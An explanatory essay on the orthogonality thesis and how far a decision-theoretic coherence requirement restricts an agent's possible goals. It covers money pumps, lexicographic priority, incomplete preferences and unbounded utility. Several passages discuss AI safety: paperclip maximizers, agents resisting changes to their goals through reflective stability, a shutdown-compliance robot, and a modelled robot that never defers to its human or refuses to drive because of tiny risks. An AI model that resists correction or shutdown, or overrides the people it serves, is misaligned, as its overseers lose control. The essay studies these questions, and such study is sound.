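# Coherent goals and the orthogonality thesis: how much a coherence requirement excludes

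## What does the orthogonality thesis claim, and why limit it to coherent goals?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. If the thesis is true, a machine could be more intelligent than any human and still have making paperclips as its only final goal. Writers on AI risk use this "paperclip maximizer" as their stock example, and they use the thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is good and then do it.

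Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often add the condition that the goals must be coherent. At a minimum, this rules out circular preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders tend to think the condition takes nothing important away from the thesis. Judging whether they are right requires knowing what the thesis claims without the condition and exactly what the condition demands.

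### Bostrom's statement

The orthogonality thesis gets its name and usual wording from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, where each point is a possible agent. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. The idea is that an agent's position on one axis puts almost no limit on its position on the other.

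Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so roughly how good an agent is at achieving its goals, whether or not those goals are sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a hedonist who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan flawlessly, which is all the thesis requires. He treats morality the same way. There may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who grasped them, but an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

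The phrase "more or less" occurs twice in the thesis, once for levels of intelligence and once for goals, because Bostrom recognizes a few weak constraints. A very dim system might not have enough memory for complicated motivations. To count as having those motivations, it may also need them built into how it makes decisions, which takes processing power. And an intelligent system that can rewrite itself, and urgently wants to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom gives these as examples, not a full list, but he doesn't mention incoherent preferences among them.

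Other defenders have narrowed the range of goals more openly. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, writes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He defends a version that excludes goals too complex for an agent to work with and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. So a coherence condition would not be the first restriction a defender has put on the thesis.

The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates two easily confused claims: that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, and that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Bostrom's thesis is the first, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing would be easy in practice. People who use the thesis in arguments about risk often want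 a claim of intermediate strength. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for instance, restates the thesis as the claim that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and the other main source for the thesis, splits it in two. In his article *Orthogonality Thesis*, he asks the reader to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip humanity makes. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips each policy would produce and looking for one that would produce many. They would still grow food, because starving people make few paperclips. Yudkowsky reasons that if minds can do all this for pay, a mind can also do it because it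 wants paperclips.

The weak form of the thesis is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form is that such an agent need not be convoluted, inefficient or unable to examine its own workings, and is no harder to build or run than the goal is to pursue. Yudkowsky describes a case that would refute the strong form. Suppose an agent could go on wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a defect of self-reflection stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this defect also limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for a fee would not have the defect and could be far more intelligent. The strong form would then be false, though the weak form might still be true.

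Both forms take the difficulty of the goal as given, so neither implies that an agent could competently pursue an intractable goal. One of Yudkowsky's examples is making a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Nobody could make progress on that, or on making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, however much they were paid. The thesis also doesn't require every design to be compatible with every goal, only that at least one suitable agent exists in the space of possible designs. It is therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal.

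He cares about the thesis for a practical reason. He treats it as a key premise for two further claims: that people could build a nice AI, and that they could also botch the attempt, in which case the AI would not decide to be nice on its own.

### What coherence asks of preferences

The coherence requirement relies on the idea that an agent's goal lets it score outcomes. An outcome is anything the agent's preferences rank, under some chosen description. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For a paperclip maximizer, that number could be the number of paperclips. When the agent is unsure what will happen, it scores a plan by its expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A plan that yields 100 paperclips for certain scores 100, while a plan with an even chance of 300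 paperclips or none scores 150, so the maximizer takes the gamble.

This picture separates what an agent knows from what it values, which is one reason the orthogonality thesis looks natural to anyone trained in decision theory. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the thesis to this separation but rejects it, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. That objection is about where minds come from. Even if we accept the separation, the coherence condition raises a different problem, because some sets of preferences have no utility function.

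John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents their theorem. Preferences that satisfy all four are coherent.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives a good example of how this might fail. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. Adding a dollar to the egg tests whether they are indifferent, because an indifferent person would then take the egg and the dollar. Someone who still prefers neither has a gap in their preferences, which violates completeness.

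Transitivity requires, for example, that a traveller who likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, also likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam. Circular preferences violate this axiom.

Continuity is the requirement that some gamble between the best and the worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. Suppose the traveller ranks Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam must then be worth exactly as much to the traveller as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that gamble gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 and the traveller's choices stay the same. Some people reject continuity when the worst option is death, and insist that they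 would accept no risk of dying, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

Independence is the requirement that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing leaves the preference between them as it was. Many people violate it in a case that the economist Maurice Allais devised, which one can run with a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice they can have $2,400 whichever ticket comes up, or else a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, 34 tickets pay $2,400 and the rest nothing, or else 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the rest nothing. Here many people go for the $2,500. Yet the second choice is just the first with the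 prize on the same 66 tickets cut from $2,400 to zero on both sides. Writing *u* for utility, the two preferences come to this:

- first choice: 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)
- second choice: 0.34 × u($2,400) < 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0)

No assignment of numbers satisfies both lines.

The four axioms govern an agent's preference pattern, meaning the full set of its pairwise preferences among options. They don't refer to goal content, which is the state of the world that a goal aims at. An agent can satisfy them by ranking outcomes by the number of paperclips or by how well people's lives go. This is why defenders of orthogonality can readily accept the axioms.

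### The money pump

The best-known argument that a highly intelligent agent should satisfy the axioms is that violating them can lose it money. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, a quince to an apple, and any fruit to none. The agent starts with an apple and one dollar, and it will pay a cent for each swap to a fruit it prefers.

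An agent might have an apple and a dollar, and prefer quinces to apples, pears to quinces, and apples to pears. It pays a cent to trade the apple for a quince, another cent to trade the quince for a pear, and a third to trade the pear for an apple. The agent welcomed every trade, but it now has the apple it began with and only 97 cents. After 33 rounds it would have an apple and one cent. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign the apple a higher number than the pear, the pear a higher one than the quince, and the quince a higher one than the apple.

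An agent that knows the whole sequence in advance can escape this version. It sees that it would accept the third trade, so taking the second would leave it with an apple at a cost of three cents. It would rather have a quince at a cost of one cent, so it stops after the first trade. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. With the fruit, the agent starts with an apple, and any deal it accepts ends the bargaining. The trader first offers to let it keep the apple for a cent. If it refuses, the trader offers a pear for the apple, and if it refuses that, a quince for the apple. The agent reasons backwards. It would accept the last offer, since it prefers a quince to an apple. Refusing the second offer would therefore get it a quince, and it prefers a pear, so it would accept the second offer. This means that refusing the first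 offer would get it a pear, and it prefers an apple that costs a cent. Its foresight thus leads it to pay the cent, although it could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers.

Circular preferences also cause losses when there is no swindler. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky repeats a remark by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky also stresses that the argument settles little about what to prefer. Three pizza toppings have six consistent orderings, and any of them stops the waste, so the argument gives no reason to like pineapple more than mushrooms.

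Theorists dispute whether arguments of this kind establish every axiom, especially completeness. Gustafsson defends money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. Thornley replies that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid every money pump for completeness if it never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. The dispute also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

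Even a money pump that works shows only that an agent would lose by its own standards in certain situations, not that such an agent is impossible. According to AI Impacts, the threat of loss would make an agent more coherent only if the agent detected the flaw, stood to lose enough to care, wanted to avoid the loss, and could change its own preferences. This matters for the orthogonality thesis because an agent that loses a cent now and then is still a possible agent. But the money pump does make it doubtful that a mind with circular preferences could be *very* good at getting what it wants, since whichever fruit it gets, it wants a different one. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at getting what one wants, so defenders of the thesis have a principled reason to exclude circular preferences from it.

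### The exchange of January 2016

The mathematician Anton Geraschenko thought they had dropped them too quickly. His comment, *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, appeared on 15 January 2016 on Arbital, the online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky had written his article on the thesis. Geraschenko listed five kinds of arbitrarily powerful agent and asked which could exist: agents with circular preferences, agents that maximize paperclips, agents that maximize phlogiston (a substance that early chemists wrongly believed burning things release), agents that cannot reflect on themselves, and agents that share humanity's values.

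Proponents had told him that the first kind was impossible, because "goal space" excludes circular preferences. He questioned how anyone decides what goal space contains. If it contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence does not exclude, he thought the thesis unlikely, since a better understanding would very probably exclude more. If it contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is a tautology and distracts from finding out what those goals are. Geraschenko suspected that people switch between the two definitions, defending the thesis under the second, where it is true but useless, and then applying it under the first, where it is useful but implausible.

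Yudkowsky admitted that the oldest argument for orthogonality could also be used to support powerful agents with circular preferences. That argument holds that the space of possible minds is so large that it must contain minds with almost any goal. Its support for circular preferences suggests that it is too crude to be more than an intuition pump. He thought the later arguments did better, starting with the one from reflective stability. Gandhi, who does not want people murdered, would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder them, and a paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to rewrite itself into something that makes fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky wrote that this argument does not support circular preferences. He did not explain why, but presumably an agent with such preferences has no settled ranking of its possible future selves, and so has no steady reason to protect its current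 self.

He then asked why the point mattered. He wrote that all the arguments he knew of that depend on orthogonality survive even if we exclude every agent with circular preferences. The remaining agents should still include a friendly one and a paperclip maximizer.

Geraschenko replied that he had meant circular preferences only as an example of something that the number of possible minds seems to support but that fails for another reason. Arguing from that number, he said, is like claiming that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. He expected that there could be theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky answered that the number of possible minds does at least favour claims that some AI has a given property over claims that every AI has it, even if it would prove far too much as the whole argument.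 In his last comment in the thread, which survives beneath Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Geraschenko used circular preferences to challenge the appeal to reflective stability. He argued that Gandhi's refusal shows that agents will try to keep their preferences, but not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so, and that an agent that kept circular preferences might be unable to.

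Yudkowsky and Geraschenko were to some extent answering different questions. Yudkowsky seems right that no argument about AI risk had ever relied on an agent with circular preferences. But he defended the restriction by naming two agents that satisfy it. The thesis is about more or less any final goal, and two examples cannot show how much of that range is left. Geraschenko gave reasons to expect further exclusions but did not identify an excluded goal that anyone would care about losing.

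How many goals the coherence requirement excludes is a separate question from whether any argument needed those goals. The requirement might exclude an enormous number of preference patterns but no goal that anybody had a use for, or it might exclude a single goal that an important argument relied on. Bostrom's phrase "more or less any" depends on the answer to the first question, while Yudkowsky's reply was about the second.

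## How is a goal turned into a coherent utility function, and what does that change?

Yudkowsky took for granted that a paperclip maximizer and a friendly agent both pass the coherence test. Checking this takes only a few lines if every outcome already has a number. The hard direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that any preferences satisfying the four axioms fit some utility function. The easy direction derives the axioms from a utility function, so one can build coherent preferences by choosing the outcomes, giving each any finite number, and ranking gambles by their expected value.

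Take gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, so that every expected value is itself finite. All four axioms then follow:

- Completeness: of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as large as y, and y at least as large as z, then x is at least as large as z.
- Continuity: suppose A, B and C have utilities a > b > c. A gamble that gives A with probability (b − c)/(a − c), and C otherwise, has an expected utility of exactly b.
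- Independence: mix A with some third option, then mix B with the same option in the same proportions, so that A and B each come up with probability p. The two mixtures differ in expected utility by p(a − b), which has the same sign as a − b.

The proof doesn't depend on what the numbers represent, which could be paperclips, happy lives or spelling mistakes. In the published version of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong says that if designers wrote a utility function into an AI's program, the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of that AI, because they could swap in any other function. He adds that neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't have this neat structure, so he doesn't assume it in most of the paper.

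Most goals don't specify numerical utilities, so someone has to assign them, and doing so settles questions the goal left open. The result is a coherent version of the goal, meaning a utility function that keeps the goal's content and satisfies the axioms. One goal can have many coherent versions, and they don't all lead to the same behavior.

### Paperclips, honesty and a pair of aims

Even a goal as simple as having as many paperclips as possible can be turned into more than one coherent utility function. The goal only ranks sure outcomes: 300 paperclips are better than 100, and 100 are better than none. It leaves open how much risk to run. An agent whose utility is the number of paperclips prefers an even chance of 300 or none to a sure 100, as the previous section showed. An agent whose utility is the square root of that number ranks sure outcomes in the same order, but it prefers the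 sure 100, which has a utility of 10, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of about 8.7.

Rules seem harder to turn into numbers, but Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* suggests scoring an agent 1 if it never decides wrongly and 0 if it ever does. If the rule is "never lie", the expected utility of a plan is the probability that the agent never lies in its whole existence. Nothing else about the outcome affects the score, so no benefit can make up for a lie.

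Under this function, an agent that has told a single lie scores 0 whatever it does next, so it becomes indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Subtracting one point per lie would keep it caring after a lapse, but then it would lie today to save itself from lying twice next week. Someone who takes the rule seriously may well dislike both versions. A third version, for an agent with one chance to lie each day, avoids both problems by making each day's penalty for lying a third of the previous day's. The penalties for lying on every later day, forever, then add up to only half the penalty for lying today, since 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + ... = 1/2. The agent therefore never lies today to prevent later lies, and after a lapse it still prefers not to lie again. All three functions satisfy the axioms, and the rule "never lie" doesn't determine which one to use.

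This works only if an act's outcome includes the act itself. Moral philosophers use the term "consequentializing" for rebuilding a theory of right and wrong as a ranking of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, they now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be true if the agent performed it, such as the fact that it was a lie or a broken promise.

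The ranking also has to refer to the agent. The encyclopedia's example is Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises by breaking one of his own. If Abe wants as few broken promises as possible, he should break his. That conflicts with the common-sense view that he should keep it. Philosophers usually accommodate this view by giving Abe his own ranking, in which his breaking a promise is worse than two other people breaking theirs. This move is controversial in ethics, because many people want to know which outcome is better independently of any agent. It raises no such problem in decision theory, where a utility function already belongs to a particular agent.

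The third case is an agent with two aims, such as making paperclips and making staples. Adding them up with weights gives a single utility function:

utility = w × (number of paperclips) + (1 − w) × (number of staples)

With w at 0.75, a paperclip is worth three staples. Each outcome gets one finite number, so the axioms hold as before. Armstrong relies on a similar step when he argues that two agents with different goals could merge into one, provided they have a way to settle how much each goal counts. But wanting both paperclips and staples doesn't determine the weight. The weight is new information, and every value between 0 and 1 yields a coherent agent that wants both.

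In all three cases, the recipe filled in something the goal didn't specify. But some goals have a definite feature that the recipe has to remove.

### Absolute priority

An agent might refuse to set an exchange rate between two aims because it puts one first, no matter how much of the other it must give up. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) gives the example of Maggie, who can end up at the aquarium, at the park or at home. She always prefers the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and she considers her chance of the park only to break ties. She therefore prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium, with home as the alternative, to a sure trip to the park.

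Maggie's preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy independence, but they violate continuity. Continuity requires some gamble between the aquarium and home that she likes exactly as much as the park. She likes a gamble less than the park if it has no chance of the aquarium, since that means staying at home, and more than the park if it has any chance of the aquarium. No probability makes her like the two equally, so no assignment of ordinary numbers fits her preferences.

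She can still have a utility function if its values can come from a number system larger than the reals. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) drop continuity and require a weaker kind of coherence: roughly, no finite set of trades the agent would accept, in any positive amounts, may add up to a loss. They prove that a complete ranking of a sufficiently rich set of gambles meets this standard exactly when it matches the gambles' expected values in some ordered number system that contains the reals. Their gambles have numerical payoffs, but they say routine arguments extend the result to von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting.

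The larger systems contain infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is one of them, Maggie's aquarium can have utility 1, her park ε and her home 0. A one-in-a-billion chance of the aquarium then has an expected utility of 0.000000001, which is larger than ε, as it should be. The gamble that continuity requires would have to give the aquarium a probability of ε, and no ordinary probability is that small.

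So whether coherence excludes absolute priority depends on whether coherence requires continuity. The case that it does is weak. Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump for continuity. Russell and Isaacs deny that rationality forbids one thing from being infinitely better than another, and they repeat Isaacs's earlier remark that theorists assume otherwise only because it makes the mathematics easier.

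Someone who insists on continuity has to replace the priority with a large weight. If the aquarium is worth a million and the park 1, the new Maggie can choose differently from the old one only when her options differ by less than about one in a million in her chance of the aquarium. This works because the lesser aim can never be worth more than one trip to the park. If its value could add up without limit, no fixed weight would be large enough.

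Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, run into this problem with a robot that should always comply when a human tells it to shut down or to stay on. They suppose that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the robot's tasks. The robot's utility is then the value of the task plus a bonus for complying. The bonus has to exceed any difference the task could make or, in a series of tasks, any difference they could make together. The series might be of any length, so no finite bonus is sure to be large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus a good result is no larger than infinity plus a bad one, and the robot could no longer tell good work from bad. Their solution is the same as Maggie's. The robot's utility is a pair of numbers,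 the first for compliance and the second for the tasks, and the second matters only when the first is tied.

One problem with this solution is that ties can be rare. Benavoli and colleagues imagine a robot whose first priority is not to kill. Driving always carries some small chance of killing someone, so the robot might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. In a world with people in it, almost every act makes someone's death slightly more or less likely. A robot that put "do not kill" strictly above "make paperclips" would therefore spend its time on tiny differences in the risk of death and rarely make paperclips. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is more tractable, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for what follows it. For most other aims, a very large finite weight is probably closer to what people mean when they say that something comes first.

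### Preferences with gaps

A single utility function cannot represent the person from the previous section who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, with or without an extra dollar. It would have to give the egg and the album the same number, so whichever came with the extra dollar would get a higher number, implying a preference the person doesn't have.

Two functions can do it. Suppose one reflects what the things would sell for and the other what they mean to the owner:

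| | Egg | Egg and a dollar | Album |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Sentiment | 5 | 6 | 10 |

The person prefers one option to another only if both functions rank it higher. Both rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone. They rank the album and the egg differently, whether or not the egg comes with the dollar, so the person has no preference between them. *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) traces how economists developed this approach. Robert Aumann showed that sets of expected utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok later refined the result.

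Moral philosophers have arrived at much the same structure from a different starting point. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. According to common sense, you may take the aspirin or give it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that gets this result by ranking acts in two ways, by how good they are overall and by how good they are for everyone but you. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher in both. Taking the aspirin ranks higher in the first and giving it away ranks higher in the second, so you may do either.

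To make preferences with gaps fit all four axioms, someone has to merge the functions into one, typically with weights. If money gets more than half the weight in the table, the person prefers the egg, and if it gets less, the album. Pedersen and Alexander also prove that any preferences that meet their standard can be extended to a complete set that still meets it, but the preferences don't determine which complete set to use. Aryal objects that a single function "either discards meaningful information or forces arbitrary aggregation".

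Sets of ordinary utility functions can't represent absolute priority. Suppose every function in the set assigns 0 to Maggie staying at home. She prefers even the tiniest chance of the aquarium to the park, so in each function the park's number must be smaller than every positive fraction of the aquarium's. No positive real number is that small, so the park's number is 0 or less in every function, and none of them represents her preference for the park over staying at home. Aryal proves a similar impossibility for lexicographic preferences, which rank options by the first component and then by the next, the way a dictionary orders words.

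Benavoli and colleagues argue that filling the gaps in someone's preferences can do real damage when a machine is trying to learn what that person wants, even though a person who has to choose will choose something. In their model, a robot helps a human whose utility function only she knows. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to her. It learns about her from her choices between pairs of options.

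Suppose that she is fully rational but has two utility functions, and that the robot's designers make her choose even when the two disagree. She settles each such case by weighing one function against the other, but the weight she gives each varies a little from one occasion to the next, so she may pick x over y on Monday and y over x on Tuesday. The robot interprets this as error. They prove that a robot with a single best guess about her utility, and no uncertainty around it, will then never defer to her, because it assumes it knows what she wants better than she does. If she can answer that two options are incomparable, and the robot keeps track of both functions, deferring is never a dominated choice as long as she is rational. They point out that the companies that train language models on human preferences generally make their annotators pick a winner, a procedure they call "flawed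 from the start".

The proof depends on an assumption about how people make forced choices, though other mechanisms reportedly have the same effect. The proof also doesn't rule out another remedy, since a robot that is uncertain about a person's utility may defer to her even if her answers look noisy. The word "requires" in the title is therefore a little strong. But the example does identify a goal that the recipe distorts. If a machine's goal is to do what some person prefers, and her preferences have gaps, every complete version of the goal attributes to her some preferences that she doesn't have.

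### Counting paperclips without limit

The easy direction of the theorem assumed that gambles have finitely many outcomes. Without that assumption, the plain paperclip count gets into trouble. Flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and pay 2 paperclips if that happens on the first flip, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third and so on. The gamble pays 2^k paperclips with probability 2^−k. Every prize is finite, and the probabilities add up to 1. The expected number of paperclips is

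(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which is infinite. This is the St. Petersburg gamble, a puzzle from the eighteenth century.

Continuity fails because no probability of playing the gamble, with no paperclips otherwise, is exactly as good as one paperclip. Any probability above zero gives an infinite expectation and is better, while zero probability is worse. Independence also fails if the agent treats all infinite expectations as equal. It prefers 100 paperclips to none, but becomes indifferent when each is mixed with an even chance of the gamble.

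The problem also affects ordinary choices. Paul Christiano points out in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022) that an agent who thinks unbounded utilities are possible should presumably give some positive probability to meeting a gamble like this one, whatever it does. Every plan then has infinite expected value, so the recipe can no longer rank building a paperclip factory above doing nothing.

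Larger number systems, which helped in Maggie's case, don't help much here, because Christiano's proof doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or even that its preferences are complete or transitive. He proves that three conditions can't all hold: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A, it recognizes an endless series of outcomes that are each more than twice as good as the last, and improving every part of a gamble improves the gamble.

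An example with paperclips illustrates the proof. Suppose a gamble pays nothing with probability 1/2, one paperclip with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on, tripling each time. The agent can replace each outcome with an even chance of the next larger prize and otherwise nothing. An even chance of one paperclip replaces the outcome of nothing, an even chance of 3, worth 1.5 on average, replaces the prize of one, and so on. The agent welcomes every replacement, so it should prefer the new gamble. But the new gamble pays one paperclip with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 3 with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on, and nothing the rest of the time. This is the original gamble, so the agent would have to prefer that gamble to itself.

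An agent is worse off if it also thinks outcomes can be bad without limit. Suppose it wants paperclips and hates staples, and it faces a gamble with a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is bad on balance, so the gamble seems worse than nothing. But if we set aside the first outcome, which is a gain, and pair the rest in order, each pair is good on balance, so the gamble seems better than nothing.

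Russell and Isaacs show how the plain count can lead to a sure loss. Lin values money the way the maximizer values paperclips, so that twice as much is always twice as good. She holds a ticket for a St. Petersburg gamble, and a stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical game plus $100. The trip to make the swap will cost her only $50, so she sets off. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's game has just paid $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's game had paid. Foreseeing such a reversal doesn't prevent the loss, because in a variant of the story she pays $50 to avoid learning how her own ticket turned out.

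They argue that Lin violates an infinite form of independence, which requires that if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first mixture is at least as good as the second, even when there are infinitely many parts. In their view, the best reasons for accepting ordinary independence apply equally to this form. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) shows that complete and transitive preferences satisfy it exactly when they can be represented by utilities that are sequences of bounded numbers, compared like words in a dictionary. Maggie therefore satisfies the infinite form, although she fails von Neumann and Morgenstern's test. Lin violates it, although she passes that test whenever there are finitely many outcomes. Whether a coherence requirement excludes Maggie or Lin depends on which axioms the defender of orthogonality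 has in mind.

Pedersen and Alexander's theorem covers unbounded gambles and would give Lin's ticket an infinite number as its expected value. This is consistent with the previous point, because their standard of coherence concerns only finite batches of trades, and Lin's mistake can arise only if the stranger's game has infinitely many possible results.

A defender of unbounded utility could restrict the agent to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that this keeps the spirit of unbounded utility, because it is unclear in what sense the remaining outcomes exist if no decision ever involves more than a few of them. Some commenters on his post would keep infinite gambles but insist that huge prizes are improbable enough that expected utility stays finite. One notes that physics may allow only finitely many possible futures, which would limit the number of paperclips, but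 this would help only an agent that is certain of the physics.

The simplest repair is a bounded utility function. If n is the number of paperclips, let the utility be n/(n + 1,000,000). More paperclips are always better, but the score never reaches 1. The St. Petersburg gamble now has a finite value, equal to that of between 19 and 20 paperclips. (Replacing the million with a trillion only raises this to about 39.)

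At small scales hardly anything changes, and the new agent still takes an even chance of 300 paperclips over a sure 100. At larger scales, it takes a sure million, which scores 0.5, over an even chance of three million, which scores 0.375, where the old agent would have gambled. It would also take the sure million over a 49 percent chance of any number of paperclips. Once it has a trillion, it won't accept more than about a one-in-a-million risk of losing them all, however many it could win.

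The bounded agent is more cautious with large numbers, and some people think this caution is a mistake. Russell and Isaacs quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who objects that bounded utility would commit us to giving up a thousand years of happiness, if they began far enough in the future, for a Snickers bar today. They find the objection powerful and say they aren't sure what to think. Yudkowsky's answer to McGee, which a commenter quotes under Christiano's post, was that "the utility function is not up for grabs". That answer is awkward for a defender of orthogonality who also wants to demand coherence, because if it allows Yudkowsky to value life without limit, it is hard to see why it wouldn't allow a paperclip maximizer to value paperclips without limit.

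### Moral views that allow dilemmas

The goals so far were rankings that ordinary numbers couldn't fully capture, but some moral views give verdicts that no ranking of outcomes can produce. Campbell Brown argues this in *Consequentialize This* (2011), against philosophers who think that every moral theory is really a form of consequentialism. He defines consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best available possible world. Consequentializing a theory means finding a ranking of worlds that makes consequentialism agree with the theory about which acts are right and which are wrong.

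Brown breaks consequentialism into three conditions, called agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance, and he finds theories that violate each. The view that Abe should keep his own promise even if two other promises are then broken violates agent neutrality, because a ranking that is the same for everyone can't support it. The second condition rules out situations where everything a person can do is wrong. Suppose a woman has promised each of two dying friends to be with them at the same hour. Some moral views say that she acts wrongly whichever promise she breaks. Consequentialism can't reproduce that verdict. If she has only two options, one of the resulting worlds is at least as good as the other, so at least one option is right, and both are right if the worlds rank equally.

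Not everyone thinks this is much of a limit. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* contrasts Brown with philosophers such as James Dreier, Martin Peterson and Douglas Portmore, who hold that every *plausible* moral theory can be consequentialized. Someone who finds true dilemmas implausible can accept Brown's argument and still hold this view.

The loss is small for the orthogonality thesis in any case. The woman will break one promise or the other, and a utility function can represent either choice. It can also represent her wish to avoid such conflicts, by giving a low number to every outcome in which she has made conflicting promises. It can't represent the judgement that she acted wrongly when nothing better was available. A theory of right and wrong has to include that judgement, but a goal can omit it because a goal only has to guide choices.

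Brown raises a more general worry that a consequentialist theory may agree with a moral rule about every act and still be a different theory. Similarly, if I hire you to paint my red house blue and you build a blue replica next door, you haven't done the job. On the consequentializer's behalf, Brown answers that "the good" can mean whatever agents ought to maximize, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever burning things gave off. The worry has less force for goals, because replacing an agent's goal with a utility function that leads to all the same choices leaves the agent as dangerous or as safe as before.

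### Content and trade-offs

We can test whether the recipe has changed what a goal is about, or only how the agent balances things, by checking whether it changes the agent's ranking of outcomes that are certain. The capped paperclip count, like the square root, ranks all such outcomes exactly as the plain count does and differs only in which gambles it favours. Merging the functions behind an incomplete set of preferences gives the agent exchange rates, which add rankings where there were none. If every function gets some weight, merging reverses none of the old rankings, so the goal's content stays the same here too.

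A goal that gives one aim absolute priority can fail the test. Suppose a machine should never kill anyone and should otherwise make paperclips, and its designers put a large finite weight on not killing and value paperclips by their plain count. The machine will then take an action that is certain to kill someone if it gains enough paperclips by doing so, which makes it hard to call its utility function a version of the original goal.

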